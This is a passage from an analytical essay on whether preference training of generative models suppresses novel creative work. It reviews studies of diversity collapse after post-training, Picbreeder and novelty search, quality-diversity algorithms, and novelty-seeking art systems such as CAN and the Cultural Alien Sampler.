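- Expert curation, in which editors or judges pick the best few from a pool.
- Community votes, which add up many people's upvotes, citations or other responses.

For each of 42 prediction tasks, Spangher and colleagues compared a model that used only scores on written criteria with a full model that also took the text itself as input. A criterion for stories might be that small tensions keep the pages turning. The full model resembles a reward model trained on votes, while the other resembles the checklist rewards that Ban and colleagues added for images. The researchers measured how much of the predictable preference the criteria captured as

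articulable share = (AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

AUC is another name for AUROC, the measure used in the tests of image reward models, where 0.5 is chance. For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a forum for short stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.79, so the criteria account for 57% of the full model's improvement over chance. But the full model had learned some irrelevant signals, and controlling for these lowered its AUC towards 0.73. That would raise the share to about 72% if the criteria's score stayed the same. The criteria therefore do miss something, but how much is uncertain.

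Expert curation was the easiest kind of preference to put into words, and community votes were the hardest. For academic papers, criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference in prizes, 61% in acceptances and 58% in citations. The contrast was sharper in creative writing, where the criteria captured everything the full model could predict about best-of lists. The share that the criteria missed tended to grow with the number of people involved in a decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks).

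This result complicates the hope that curators will protect work that breaks the rules. The part of curators' choices that a model can learn looks more like a set of statable standards than the part it can learn from a crowd's choices. But curators' choices were also often the least predictable overall. An editor's decision to take a risk on one strange story belongs to the part that neither model could predict, and training on the pooled choices of many editors would treat it as noise. A developer could therefore hire excellent editors and still end up with a model that hasn't learned to take such risks.

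### What written criteria leave out

Spangher and colleagues asked two annotators what distinguished texts that the full model scored high and the criteria scored low. They summarize these texts as novel, clearly written and surprising. The paper's percentages, multiplied out, imply that about 32% of the texts stood out for clear writing, 27% for a twist and 17% for novelty of concept, approach or style. The criteria therefore miss some novelty, but they miss clear writing more often.

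The full model also predicts that people will like this kind of novelty. An upvoted horror story with a fresh idea is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which raters give low ratings to anything new. But it is weak evidence about work that most of its first audience disliked, such as *Olympia*.

The findings suggest that the choice between votes and written criteria matters. The researchers generated 18 stories for each prompt, added human-written ones, and had both the full model and the criteria-based model rank them. On average, the full model's top-ranked story came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking, while the criteria-based model's top-ranked story came at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based model favored a scene between a master and an apprentice, with plenty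 of dialogue and a strong payoff, while the full model favored a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria-based model gave more weight to escalation and payoff, and the full model to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Selecting stories by criteria people can state tends to lose qualities they value but can't state. The experiment only reranked finished stories and had no human votes on them, so it doesn't show how far a generator would drift in training. On real stories, where the community's choice was known, the full model picked the winner 6 percentage points more often than the criteria did (95% interval 1 to 11). For creative writing, replacing readers' votes with a rubric would probably lose somewhat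 more of what readers value.

None of this shows that later readers would agree with the full model. The researchers did run tests across time, but to check whether Llama-3.1-8B, the language model they trained, did well only because its original training data already included the texts. On five tasks, the gap between the full model and the criteria was about the same for texts from before and after December 2023, when Llama's original training data ended. They also trained a full model on papers from before that date and tested it on later ones. Both tests pair each text with the response of its own time, but testing for delayed recognition requires early and late judgments of the same text.

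Academic citations come a little closer, because they accumulate for years after a jury awards its prizes. Spangher and colleagues found only modest agreement between the criteria that predict citations and those that predict prizes (rank correlation 0.47), so later readers of research evidently value somewhat different things than prize juries do. But citations also measure popularity and usefulness, and a paper can receive few citations without anyone having rejected it.

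### Comparing models before and after training

If readers' choices favor easy and familiar writing, models tuned on those choices should produce a narrower range of writing, and several comparisons find that they do. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) reports less conceptual diversity in aligned models, meaning those trained on preferences, than in models without that training. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) followed one model family's fiction through successive stages of training and reports that it became less varied in theme, emotion and style. It also cites work by West and Potts (2025), in which base models did better than their aligned versions at tasks that need unpredictable output, including creative writing.

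Such comparisons often attribute every difference between the base model and the finished one to preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated the training stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They used Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after every stage, and generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. They mainly measured variety as the average distance in meaning between answers. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

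| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference stage | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think version, nearly all the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning on example answers from just two other language models. The Instruct version started from the narrowed Think model and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety when it trained on examples from more sources, but preference training then removed much of what it had regained. Preference training can therefore reduce variety severely, and the size of the reduction depends on how much variety is left when it begins.

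The effect of human taste is harder to isolate. Language models rather than people judged some of the preference pairs, and the models that wrote the supervised examples had themselves been post-trained. Some of the loss in the supervised stage could therefore come from other developers' preference data, a possibility Karouzos and colleagues did not test. The reinforcement-learning stage rewarded answers that a program could check, so its results are not evidence about readers' taste.

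In creative writing, the base model's 16 stories for a prompt were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct ones, and those of the finished Think and Instruct models to about 2.6. The average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, on a scale where 0 means that all the stories have the same meaning. A measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for Think, so its stories were more alike than the base model's despite using more varied words.

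A language model acting as judge rated the finished models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. This may partly be because a tuned judge is biased toward tuned prose, but base models ramble, and some of the lost variety must have been bad writing. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated how much of the loss of variety remained when they counted only correct answers. It was about 83% for one test of following instructions and under 10% for one set of programming problems. Stories have no answer key, so nobody can do the same calculation for them.

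### Evidence that tuning preserves variety

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety among bad outputs is of little use. They counted only variety among outputs that pass a quality threshold, and found more of it in preference-tuned models than in base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone. This was because the preference-tuned models produced more good outputs, not because those outputs were more varied. Suppose a base model writes 100 answers, of which 10 are usable and all different, while a tuned model writes 90 usable answers that contain only 20 different ideas. The tuned model gives its user twice as many usable ideas, even though it often repeats itself.

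This matches the arithmetic for weak tuning, where removing bungled pictures made room for an unpopular style. But Shypula and colleagues used tasks that a computer could grade. For fiction, someone would have to decide which stories pass. If current readers decide, a story that they reject but later readers would admire counts as a failure before anyone measures variety. The method can show that a tuned model offers more of what people already accept, but not whether tuning selects against novel work that they reject.

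The two studies also disagree about which kind of variety is lost. Shypula and colleagues found less variety in wording and sentence structure, but not in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues mostly found the reverse. Different tasks and the quality threshold probably explain some of the disagreement, but generalizing from either result would be unwise.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tracked the emotional arcs of stories and the types of opening they used, which are closer to what a reader would notice. The range of both narrowed even when the training method was designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training finds and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. For example, a slight preference for stories that end in consolation could lead nearly every story to end that way, and a measure of varied wording would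 not detect the change.

People have long disputed whether preference training narrows a model's output. An influential LessWrong post reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept choosing 97 when asked for a random number, and many readers blamed preference training. OpenAI later revealed that it had made the model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture then tested text-davinci-003, which was trained on preferences with a reward model, and it did not fixate on 97. They also found that the base model did not consistently spread its probabilities more widely than its fine-tuned versions. They later qualified this finding because OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities had become less reliable after preference training.

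A commenter replied that text-davinci-003 was still much worse at poetry. It produced greeting-card verse and kept rhyming when told not to, whereas text-davinci-002 easily changed subject and form. The commenter suggested that a model could have many choices for the next word and still produce much the same text every time. Karouzos and colleagues later found a similar pattern in stories, and Davis's tables also show the compulsive rhyming. The post is now mainly of historical interest, but its suggestion that supervised fine-tuning may be partly to blame has held up well.

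### Three years of released models

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested products people use. They gave the same prompts to 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. One set of prompts was the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a shoe, and the other was 100 open-ended requests of the kind users make. For each period, the researchers measured how much the answers from different providers differed.

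Models from rival companies have become more alike, at least on the prompts tested. The average distance between them fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternate Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on users' realistic requests. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, and the trend was downward every time.

The study doesn't show that preference training caused the trend. Training data, model design and the practice of training one model on another's output also changed over the same period, and these changes might have made answers more alike. Patel and colleagues describe the trend as an association. They took one answer per prompt from each model, so they measured how similar answers were between companies, not how much any single model's answers varied.

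Prompt wording also affects how varied a model's answers are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which re-examines claims that language models all give similar answers, tested six phrasings of its prompts on fifteen models. Each of the five alternative phrasings produced more varied answers than the standard one in roughly 80% to 96% of the comparisons. A low variety score therefore partly reflects the prompt's wording. Patel and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, so wording can't easily explain a decline over time unless newer models respond differently to the same wording.

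### Why variety is only indirect evidence of novelty

Measures of diversity compare a model's outputs with one another or with those of other models. They don't compare the outputs with earlier work, as a test of novelty would have to, so sixteen competent imitations of sixteen famous poets would score very well for diversity despite containing nothing new.

The reverse error is just as easy. Suppose n stories have an average distance of D from one another, and a writer replaces one of them with a story at an average distance of d from the rest. The new average is

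D + 2(d − D) / n

With 16 stories at D = 0.20, the level of the tuned Olmo models, a radically different story at d = 0.80 raises the average to 0.275. That is still about half the base model's 0.54, so a researcher would report a collapse in diversity even though the sample contained that story. With 1,000 stories, the average rises to 0.2012, too little to notice. If a model wrote such a story once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 625 sets of 16 would contain one.

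The measurements may also miss differences that matter. They usually rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, which put texts on similar subjects close together. A free-verse poem about a city might land near a rhymed one, even though the difference in form is what matters here. One of the Conjecture researchers gave up on embeddings for the opposite reason, that they put similar completions far apart. Counting ideas by hand or by category can miss novelty too. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* acknowledges that its method can't distinguish many small new ideas from one-off variation that fits no category, and an unprecedented idea would very likely go unclassified as well.

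Variety is still relevant to novelty, because a rare kind of writing usually becomes rarer when a model concentrates on a few kinds. Patel and colleagues mention an experiment in which models had to list words as unrelated to one another as possible. The models scored higher than the average person, but more than 90% of them included "ocean", so that word was not an unusual answer. Patel and colleagues also cite a study by Doshi and Hauser in which writers with access to AI-generated ideas produced stories that readers judged more creative, but that resembled one another more.

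The diversity figures don't show which works went missing. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a model could keep a wide statistical spread of opinions while dropping whole viewpoints, or look narrow and keep the ones that matter. The same applies to styles. A more direct test would measure how much each output differs from a large body of earlier writing, ask readers which of the very different ones they found worthwhile, and count these before and after preference training. It would need far more than 16 samples per prompt, and readers more patient with difficult writing than Porter and Machery's participants seem to have been.

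## Novelty search and Picbreeder

In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then computer scientists at the University of Central Florida, introduced novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that uses difference from earlier work to guide its search. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidates, choose some as parents and make slightly altered copies of them. Most choose the candidates closest to a goal, but novelty search chooses the ones least like anything it has produced before. Lehman and Stanley later argued that aiming directly at an ambitious goal is often the wrong way to reach it. If they are right, optimizing for approval could prevent a system from producing even works that its raters would love.

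### How the algorithm works

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the standard account of the method. Each round has four steps.

1. Describe what each candidate does. For a robot in a maze, the description can simply be the place where it stops.
2. Find the candidate's nearest neighbors in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates, and average its distance from them.
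3. Choose the candidates with the largest averages as parents of the next generation.
4. Add any candidate whose average exceeds a set threshold to the archive.

The average distance, or novelty score, is

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

where x is the candidate, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbors, and dist is whatever measure of difference the researcher has chosen.

Suppose that k = 2, that dist is the squared straight-line distance, and that the archive holds robots that stopped at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). In the new generation, robot A stops at (1, 1) and robot B at (6, 3). A's two nearest neighbors are at squared distances of 1 and 2, so A scores their average, 1.5. B's two nearest neighbors are A, at a squared distance of 29, and the robot at (1, 0), at 34, so B scores 31.5. If the exit is at (1, 4), A is 3 units away from it and B about 5, so a goal-directed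 search would select A, while novelty search selects B. Once B is in the archive, a later robot that stops beside it at (6, 4) scores 20.5 instead of 40.5, so novelty search gives much less reward for reaching the same area again.

### Mazes with misleading dead ends

Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. Goal-directed search chose the robots that stopped closest to the exit, and a control version chose parents at random. They ran each method 40 times on each maze.

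| Method | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Goal-directed search | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random choice of parents | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

(A later passage in the paper reports four successes for goal-directed search on the harder maze.) Even on the easier maze, novelty search was about three times as fast as goal-directed search.

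The harder maze has dead ends close to the exit, and the real route first leads away from it. Goal-directed search scores robots by how close they are to the exit, so a robot stuck in a dead end scores well. One that has started along the real route scores badly, and the search discards it before its descendants can get further. Lehman and Stanley call this deception, meaning that the steps that lead to a solution may score badly on the goal. A finger trap is similar, because you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them out.

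Novelty search also evolved better two-legged walkers. They covered an average of 4.04 meters in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 meters for those evolved by goal-directed search. The algorithm rewarded a new way of falling over as much as a good step, and once it had used up the easy ways of falling, it had to find ways of staying upright.

In these experiments, novelty search could ignore the goal only because the program checked every robot and stopped when one reached the exit. Art has no such test for success. If *Olympia* was a great painting in 1865, its first audience saw it and didn't recognize its greatness.

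### How people bred pictures

Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's group opened in 2007, let people search for pictures without any formula for novelty. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes how the site worked. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating the color of every point from its coordinates. A user looked at 15 pictures and picked one or more, and the site altered the networks behind them to make 15 new ones. After some rounds, the user could publish a result, and anyone else could continue from it, which the site called branching.

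By August 2010 users had published more than 7,500 pictures, 88% of which began as branches of an existing picture. A session lasted about 20 generations on average, but the average published picture had evolved over about 150 generations, because people built on one another's work.

Picbreeder's best-known result is a car that Stanley bred from an alien face made by another user. UCF (2015) reports that he wanted more alien faces. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), the round eyes moved lower by chance and began to look like wheels, and he followed the change until he had a sports car. Other lineages were just as indirect. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, their paper, traces one human-bred car back through a frog and an eye to a face, which someone looking for a car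 would have had no reason to pick.

### Trying to reach the same pictures on purpose

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six Picbreeder pictures as separate targets for the same algorithm. A program replaced the human user and chose the pictures that matched the target most closely, point by point. They ran the algorithm 20 times for each target, with 150 pictures per generation and up to 30,000 generations per run.

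| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

The skull's line of descent on Picbreeder took about 1,100 pictures, at 15 per generation, while each failed run went through 4.5 million. The skull's ancestors look like a crescent, a donut and a dish, so a search for resemblance to a skull discards such pictures. Woolley and Stanley add that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make the search less effective, because it would penalize these ancestors more heavily.

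But the comparison is lopsided, because the skull became a target only after someone had bred it without setting out to. Picbreeder's users would almost certainly not have produced it twice, and Woolley and Stanley describe breeding it again from scratch as "virtually impossible", even for a person. Every lottery draw likewise produces a number that hardly anyone could have picked in advance. The experiment is good evidence that resemblance to a distant target is a poor guide to reaching it, but much weaker evidence that undirected breeding is a better way to get something you want.

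The failure also depends on the search method. Earle and colleagues note that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, reproduces Picbreeder images well if the network's structure is fixed in advance. Gradient descent adjusts all the connections together in whatever direction reduces the error. Developers also use gradient-based methods to tune generative models, so the failed runs are not direct evidence about preference optimization. But gradient descent was run with the finished skull image as its target, and a masterpiece that hasn't been made yet can't serve as a target.

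### The networks behind the skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) asked whether two networks that draw the same picture also work the same way inside. They rearranged the Picbreeder skull's network into layers, replaced its connection strengths with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent until it drew a skull that looked identical to the original. Every neuron in such a network has a value at each point of the picture, so they could display each neuron as a small picture.

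In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared early and persisted, and different neurons handled the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network was a patchwork that became symmetric only in its last layer. Changing a single connection in the Picbreeder network could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while similar changes to the trained network produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's pattern a "fractured entangled representation", and found it again with two other Picbreeder images.

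This could matter for unconventional work, because an artist who breaks one rule usually keeps many others. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a butterfly with one small wing, which looks plausible if the wing's pattern shrinks along with it. This would be hard to produce with a network that represents the two wings as unrelated patches. If large models have the same defect, they will be poor at breaking rules coherently, whether or not anyone tunes them on preferences. That is still a hypothesis, because the networks in the study are tiny and draw one picture each. Kumar and colleagues also say that they are not trying to show that Picbreeder's search is superior.

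It is also unclear whether the lack of a goal produced the tidier network. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew a piece at a time, whereas the trained one was full size from the beginning. Woolley and Stanley's runs are a closer comparison because their networks grew the same way as the originals. Their successful copies of the crescent averaged about 20 functions, compared with 7 in the original. But those runs took an average of 3,500 generations, compared with 12 for the original, so their networks had far more time to accumulate unnecessary parts.

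Users may have unknowingly favored tidy networks, since they would soon have lost interest in a picture whose offspring were all garbled. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, had already studied how Picbreeder's networks became easier to vary usefully. According to Kumar and colleagues' summary of that work, the networks often had separate controls for features such as the size of an apple and the angle of its stem.

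### Stanley and Lehman's thesis

Stanley and Lehman built a general argument on these results in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). UCF quotes Stanley's cautious claim that achievement is sometimes "more effective if you do not have an explicit objective". Lehman and Stanley had made the point more strongly in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011): "Most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." They apply this to art, which in their view has no final pinnacle that everyone is working towards. Artists have conflicting aims and build on whatever others have already found.

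Stanley's main evidence from Picbreeder is that the most impressive pictures were almost never what their makers had set out to breed. But this could be because few users set out to breed a particular picture, such as a skull. Showing that aiming does harm would require comparing the success rates of users who had a target with those of users who did not. Lehman and Stanley report that people who aimed at a particular kind of picture were often frustrated, but they give no counts.

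The thesis adds a problem for preference optimization that Li's Salon Effect leaves out. Li objects that a reward model gives the wrong score to the finished work. But even a reward model that scored every finished work correctly by the taste of 2080 might give low scores to the awkward experiments from which the best of those works would have developed. A generator tuned on it would then rarely make such experiments.

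How much this matters depends on whether new work has to pass through such steps. Preference tuning mostly reweights what the reference model can already make, so a picture the model can produce in one attempt doesn't need to be developed from an earlier one. Deception becomes a concern over a longer period, when artists build on generators' output or developers train new models on it. If a generator then stopped making odd faces, we would also lose whatever people might have turned them into.

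Early steps don't always score badly. Goal-directed search solved the easier maze every time. The Salon had honored Manet before it showed *Olympia*, and in Underwood and Sellers's poetry study, following the reviewers' taste would have led towards modernist vocabulary.

### Someone has to choose the distance

Novelty search needs a measure of difference, though not of quality, and its results depend on that measure. In one test, Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by how far it stopped from the exit, so robots in different parts of the maze could count as alike. The algorithm then solved the harder maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. A crude measure was often good enough, though. When they divided the maze into a grid of 16 squares and recorded only the square where each robot stopped, novelty search still found the exit, but took about three times as long.

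Paintings have no such obvious description. Judged by composition, *Olympia* is close to Titian's *Venus of Urbino* and would score as barely novel. A measure that included the flat lighting and the model's stare would put the two far apart, but someone would have to know that these features mattered. Choosing the measure therefore means making a judgment about art before the new work exists.

Novelty search also struggles in large spaces. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze, so that robots could earn novelty by wandering into the empty area outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal-directed search in 2. Novelty search had apparently depended largely on the walls, which left robots few ways to be different without learning to get around the maze.

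The space of possible pictures has almost no constraints. Secretan and colleagues cite a calculation that about 10^1,444,944 different color images are possible at 500 by 400 pixels, and nearly all of them are random noise. If each pixel's brightness is a random number between 0 and 1, any two noise images differ by a squared distance of about 1/6 per pixel. Even after a million noise images have entered the archive, the next one is therefore as novel by this measure as the earlier ones, though it is what Kant called "original nonsense."

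Something therefore has to narrow the search. Picbreeder's networks partly did so by using functions that favor symmetry and repetition. Li's constraint injection might do the same for a human artist, since a damaged loom, like a maze wall, rules out most of the easy ways of being different. Lehman and Stanley suggest requiring candidates to meet a minimum standard, or rewarding both novelty and progress towards a goal.

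### Bringing quality back

Quality diversity algorithms apply that suggestion by keeping the best candidate of each of many kinds. In *Evolving a diversity of virtual creatures through novelty search and local competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) rewarded novelty but also had each creature compete only against those that behave most like it, so a slow crawler doesn't have to outrun a fast hopper.

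MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, is simpler. The researcher picks a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm takes a candidate from a random occupied cell, alters it, and works out which cell the result belongs in. If that cell is empty, the algorithm puts the result there. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two candidates scores higher.

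This would protect U, the unconventional picture in the earlier example that strong tuning made rare compared with the more popular C. If a grid had separate cells for harsh and polished pictures, U would never compete with C and would survive even if only 1% of raters preferred it.

This protection has two gaps. Within the cell for harsh pictures, a reward model built from average taste would still favor the picture raters disliked least, so the grid might fill with the tamest example of every kind. The researcher also has to define the cells beforehand, so a new kind of work that differs in a way the researcher didn't list lands in an existing cell and has to outscore the work already there. On a grid of subject and pose, *Olympia* would share a cell with academic nudes, and Parisian raters of 1865 would have rejected it in favor of one of them.

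Quality diversity seems to help with deception, because a candidate that looks useless for one cell may be a good starting point for another. In Stanley's case, the alien face with low eyes would have been a poor face but the best car available. Earle and colleagues note that quality diversity has improved attempts to re-evolve known Picbreeder images.

### Many preferences instead of an average

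Picbreeder itself had no separate measure of novelty, and people chose what they liked. Unlike in preference optimization, each user steered a separate branch, and no vote could overrule their choice. A majority vote will drop an unusual picture that appeals to only 1% of people. If 500 people see the picture and any of them can keep it, the chance that at least one likes it is over 99%. The chance falls to 18% if only 20 people see it, so the system also has to show unpopular work to enough users. Picbreeder's front page included eight pictures chosen at random, partly for this reason.

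Secretan and colleagues contrast this with the Living Image Project, a similar website where everyone voted on a single shared population. Each new generation needed 300 votes, and the project completed only 25 generations in 14 months. They argue that averaging votes also tends to produce pictures that please nobody. That is plausible, but the project completed too few generations to show whether averaging made the pictures duller.

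Popular approval still had some influence on Picbreeder. The site displayed its top-rated pictures prominently, and users branched from them about four times as often as from the average picture. Ratings were also informative, because top-rated pictures had about four times as many top-rated offspring as the average. Yet the published averages imply that only about 280 of the 763 top-rated pictures had top-rated parents, while nearly 400 branched from pictures that were not top-rated. If the site had kept only top-rated pictures, it would have lost the parents of more than half of the later ones.

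Many of those parents probably missed the top category because few people had rated them, not because people disliked them. A picture needed at least three ratings to qualify, and the average picture received 1.37. The result is therefore better evidence for keeping work that few people have rated than for keeping work that most people have rejected.

Picbreeder's celebrated pictures are also an odd model for the avant-garde. People admire the skull, the butterfly and the car because they look like familiar things. That is surprising in a system that usually produces blobs, but it is not new in art. Secretan and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures remain categorically different from well-known classical art, and leave open whether this difference is a shortcoming or a form of novelty.

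A separate reward model for each person would be closer to how Picbreeder works, but it would still be fitted to that person's past choices, and people's choices can change when they see something unexpected. Stanley had been choosing alien faces until the wheels appeared, and a reward model trained on those choices would probably have scored the first hint of a car as a bad face.

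## Novelty-seeking art systems built on foundation models

Picbreeder depended on people to notice when an alien face began to look like a car. Researchers have since tried to automate that kind of search, mostly with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. Their systems reward work that differs from what already exists, so we can ask whether this produces work that is good as well as new.

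### Novel, but not too novel

Novelty-seeking art systems are older than today's foundation models. *CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) described a creative adversarial network, an image generator designed to make pictures that look like art but don't belong to any known style.

They started from the psychologist D. E. Berlyne's theory that people's response to art depends on how much it arouses them. Novelty, surprise, complexity and ambiguity all raise arousal. People like a moderate amount best, because too little is boring and too much is unpleasant. Colin Martindale, another psychologist, used this to explain why art keeps changing. Audiences get used to what they often see, so artists have to keep making their work more arousing, but only slightly each time, because a big jump would put people off.

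The theory may explain delayed recognition. Suppose that liking peaks at an arousal level of 5 and turns to dislike above 8. A ballet at 9 repels its first audience. If its level falls by one point every ten years as people get used to similar music, it reaches the peak after forty years. By then, a work that began at 5 has become dull. Elgammal and colleagues wanted art that is "novel, but not too novel", so in this example their system would aim for 5 and would not produce the ballet.

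The system adapts an older design, the generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. A generator makes pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Elgammal and colleagues used 75,753 paintings from WikiArt and also taught the discriminator to recognize 25 styles. The generator earned a reward when the discriminator took its picture for art, and a penalty when the discriminator could identify the style:

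penalty = −Σ [ (1/K) × ln pₖ + (1 − 1/K) × ln(1 − pₖ) ]

The sum runs over the K = 25 styles, and pₖ is the probability the discriminator assigns to style k. The penalty is lowest, at about 4.2, when every style has equal probability. If the discriminator assigns 99% to one style and splits the other 1% evenly among the rest, the penalty rises to about 11.9.

A picture can confuse a classifier without having a style of its own, though, and most of the results were abstract images with no recognizable subject. The generator could depict recognizable subjects, since it produced things like portraits and landscapes without the style penalty. The system also defined "art" as whatever resembles the paintings on WikiArt, so Duchamp's urinal would probably not have counted.

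In the first experiment, 18 online workers guessed whether a person or a computer had made each picture and rated how much they liked it. The human works were 25 Abstract Expressionist paintings and 25 works from Art Basel 2016, a leading contemporary art fair.

| Pictures | Judged to be by an artist | Liking, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative adversarial network | 53% | 3.2 |
| Ordinary adversarial network | 35% | 2.8 |
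| Abstract Expressionism | 85% | 3.3 |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 2.8 |

The network's pictures did better than the Art Basel works on both questions, but the researchers had excluded Art Basel works with clear figures or obvious brushstrokes, features that would have helped people recognize the works as human-made. The guesses also depended heavily on the questionnaire. The share of raters who credited the network's pictures to an artist rose from 53% to 75% when they answered five other questions first.

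Elgammal and colleagues left the interpretation of this result open. They asked whether the raters simply preferred older styles, and whether a high rating might mean that the machine's pictures were "not that creative". The second experiment points against this, although Berlyne's theory would seem to support it by predicting that work at the frontier overwhelms casual viewers. Raters found the Art Basel works the least novel, surprising and complex of all the sets, with an average novelty of 2.69 out of 5 against 3.27 for the network's pictures. By Berlyne's account, these works were too dull for the raters, and more exposure would make them seem duller.

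The fourth experiment is the best evidence that rewarding departure from style helps, though the effect was modest. In 2017, art history students compared pictures from the full system with pictures from a version without the style penalty. They judged the full system's picture more novel 59% of the time and more appealing 60% of the time.

### Combinations that no artist has used

A more recent system looks for unusual subjects instead of ambiguous styles. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (Artiles, Yakura and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that picks concepts, such as "hunter" or "machinery", from a list of 3,500. GPT-4o turns a selection of them into a prompt, and another OpenAI model, gpt-image-1, makes the picture. One prompt from the system describes women in kimonos reclining in carrot-shaped couches that float in a dish of broth.

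The sampler consists of two copies of GPT-2, an early language model, with different training. The coherence model learned which concepts occur together in single artworks on WikiArt. The context model learned which concepts occur anywhere in the same artist's work. The program draws N = 256 candidate combinations from the coherence model, ranks them by how probable each model finds them, and scores each one as

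score = (1 − w) × (N − R_coherence) − w × (N − R_context)

where rank 1 is the most probable and w sets how much unfamiliarity counts. The best score goes to a combination that makes sense within one picture but that no artist would be likely to have used.

Artiles and colleagues set w at 0.85, so moving one place down the familiarity ranking raises a combination's score as much as moving nearly six places up the coherence ranking. A combination that comes last in both rankings scores 0, which is higher than the −10.7 of one ranked 10th for coherence and 200th for familiarity. The results therefore stay coherent mostly because the coherence model proposed all the candidates.

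The context model seems necessary. In a trial that started from "romanticism" and "mountain", every candidate contained a combination of concepts found in no single artwork, but 62% used only concepts that some individual artist had already used.

To test the sampler, the researchers had 16 art students each choose concepts over ten rounds, producing 160 pictures. They then made 160 more with each of three automatic methods: the sampler, GPT-4o and random choice. Fifty online raters compared pairs of pictures for originality and another fifty for harmony, making 5,000 comparisons on each criterion.

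On the Bradley-Terry scale, the students scored 0.055 for originality, the sampler 0.050 and GPT-4o 0.018. All three did significantly better than random choice but did not differ significantly from one another. If the scores are on the usual scale, raters would choose the sampler's picture over GPT-4o's as more original about 50.8% of the time. The paper claims that the sampler beat GPT-4o on both originality and harmony, but its results support this only for harmony. The sampler also scored higher than the students for harmony, at 0.147 to 0.094, but this difference was not significant.

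Matching the students is also a weaker result than it sounds, because the students chose concepts from the same list and gpt-image-1 made every picture. They also saw suggestions from the sampler or GPT-4o, and adopted about 15% of those suggestions. The experiment compares ways of choosing words for an image generator, so it can't show how the system compares with artists.

The sampler's clearer advantage is that it repeats itself less than GPT-4o. When GPT-4o chose from a restricted list, an average of 59% of the concepts it suggested in one run also appeared in its other runs. Without the list, the figure rose to 74%. Bioluminescence was among its most frequent suggestions. The restricted list made GPT-4o's suggestions more varied, which slightly supports Li's constraint injection.

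The sampler also inherits WikiArt's Western bias, as Artiles and colleagues acknowledge. Another limitation is that a list of concepts misses much of what makes a picture new. The list for *Olympia* might be "woman, bed, maid, cat, flowers", which would look ordinary, and no list could include a style that doesn't have a name yet.

### Picbreeder without people

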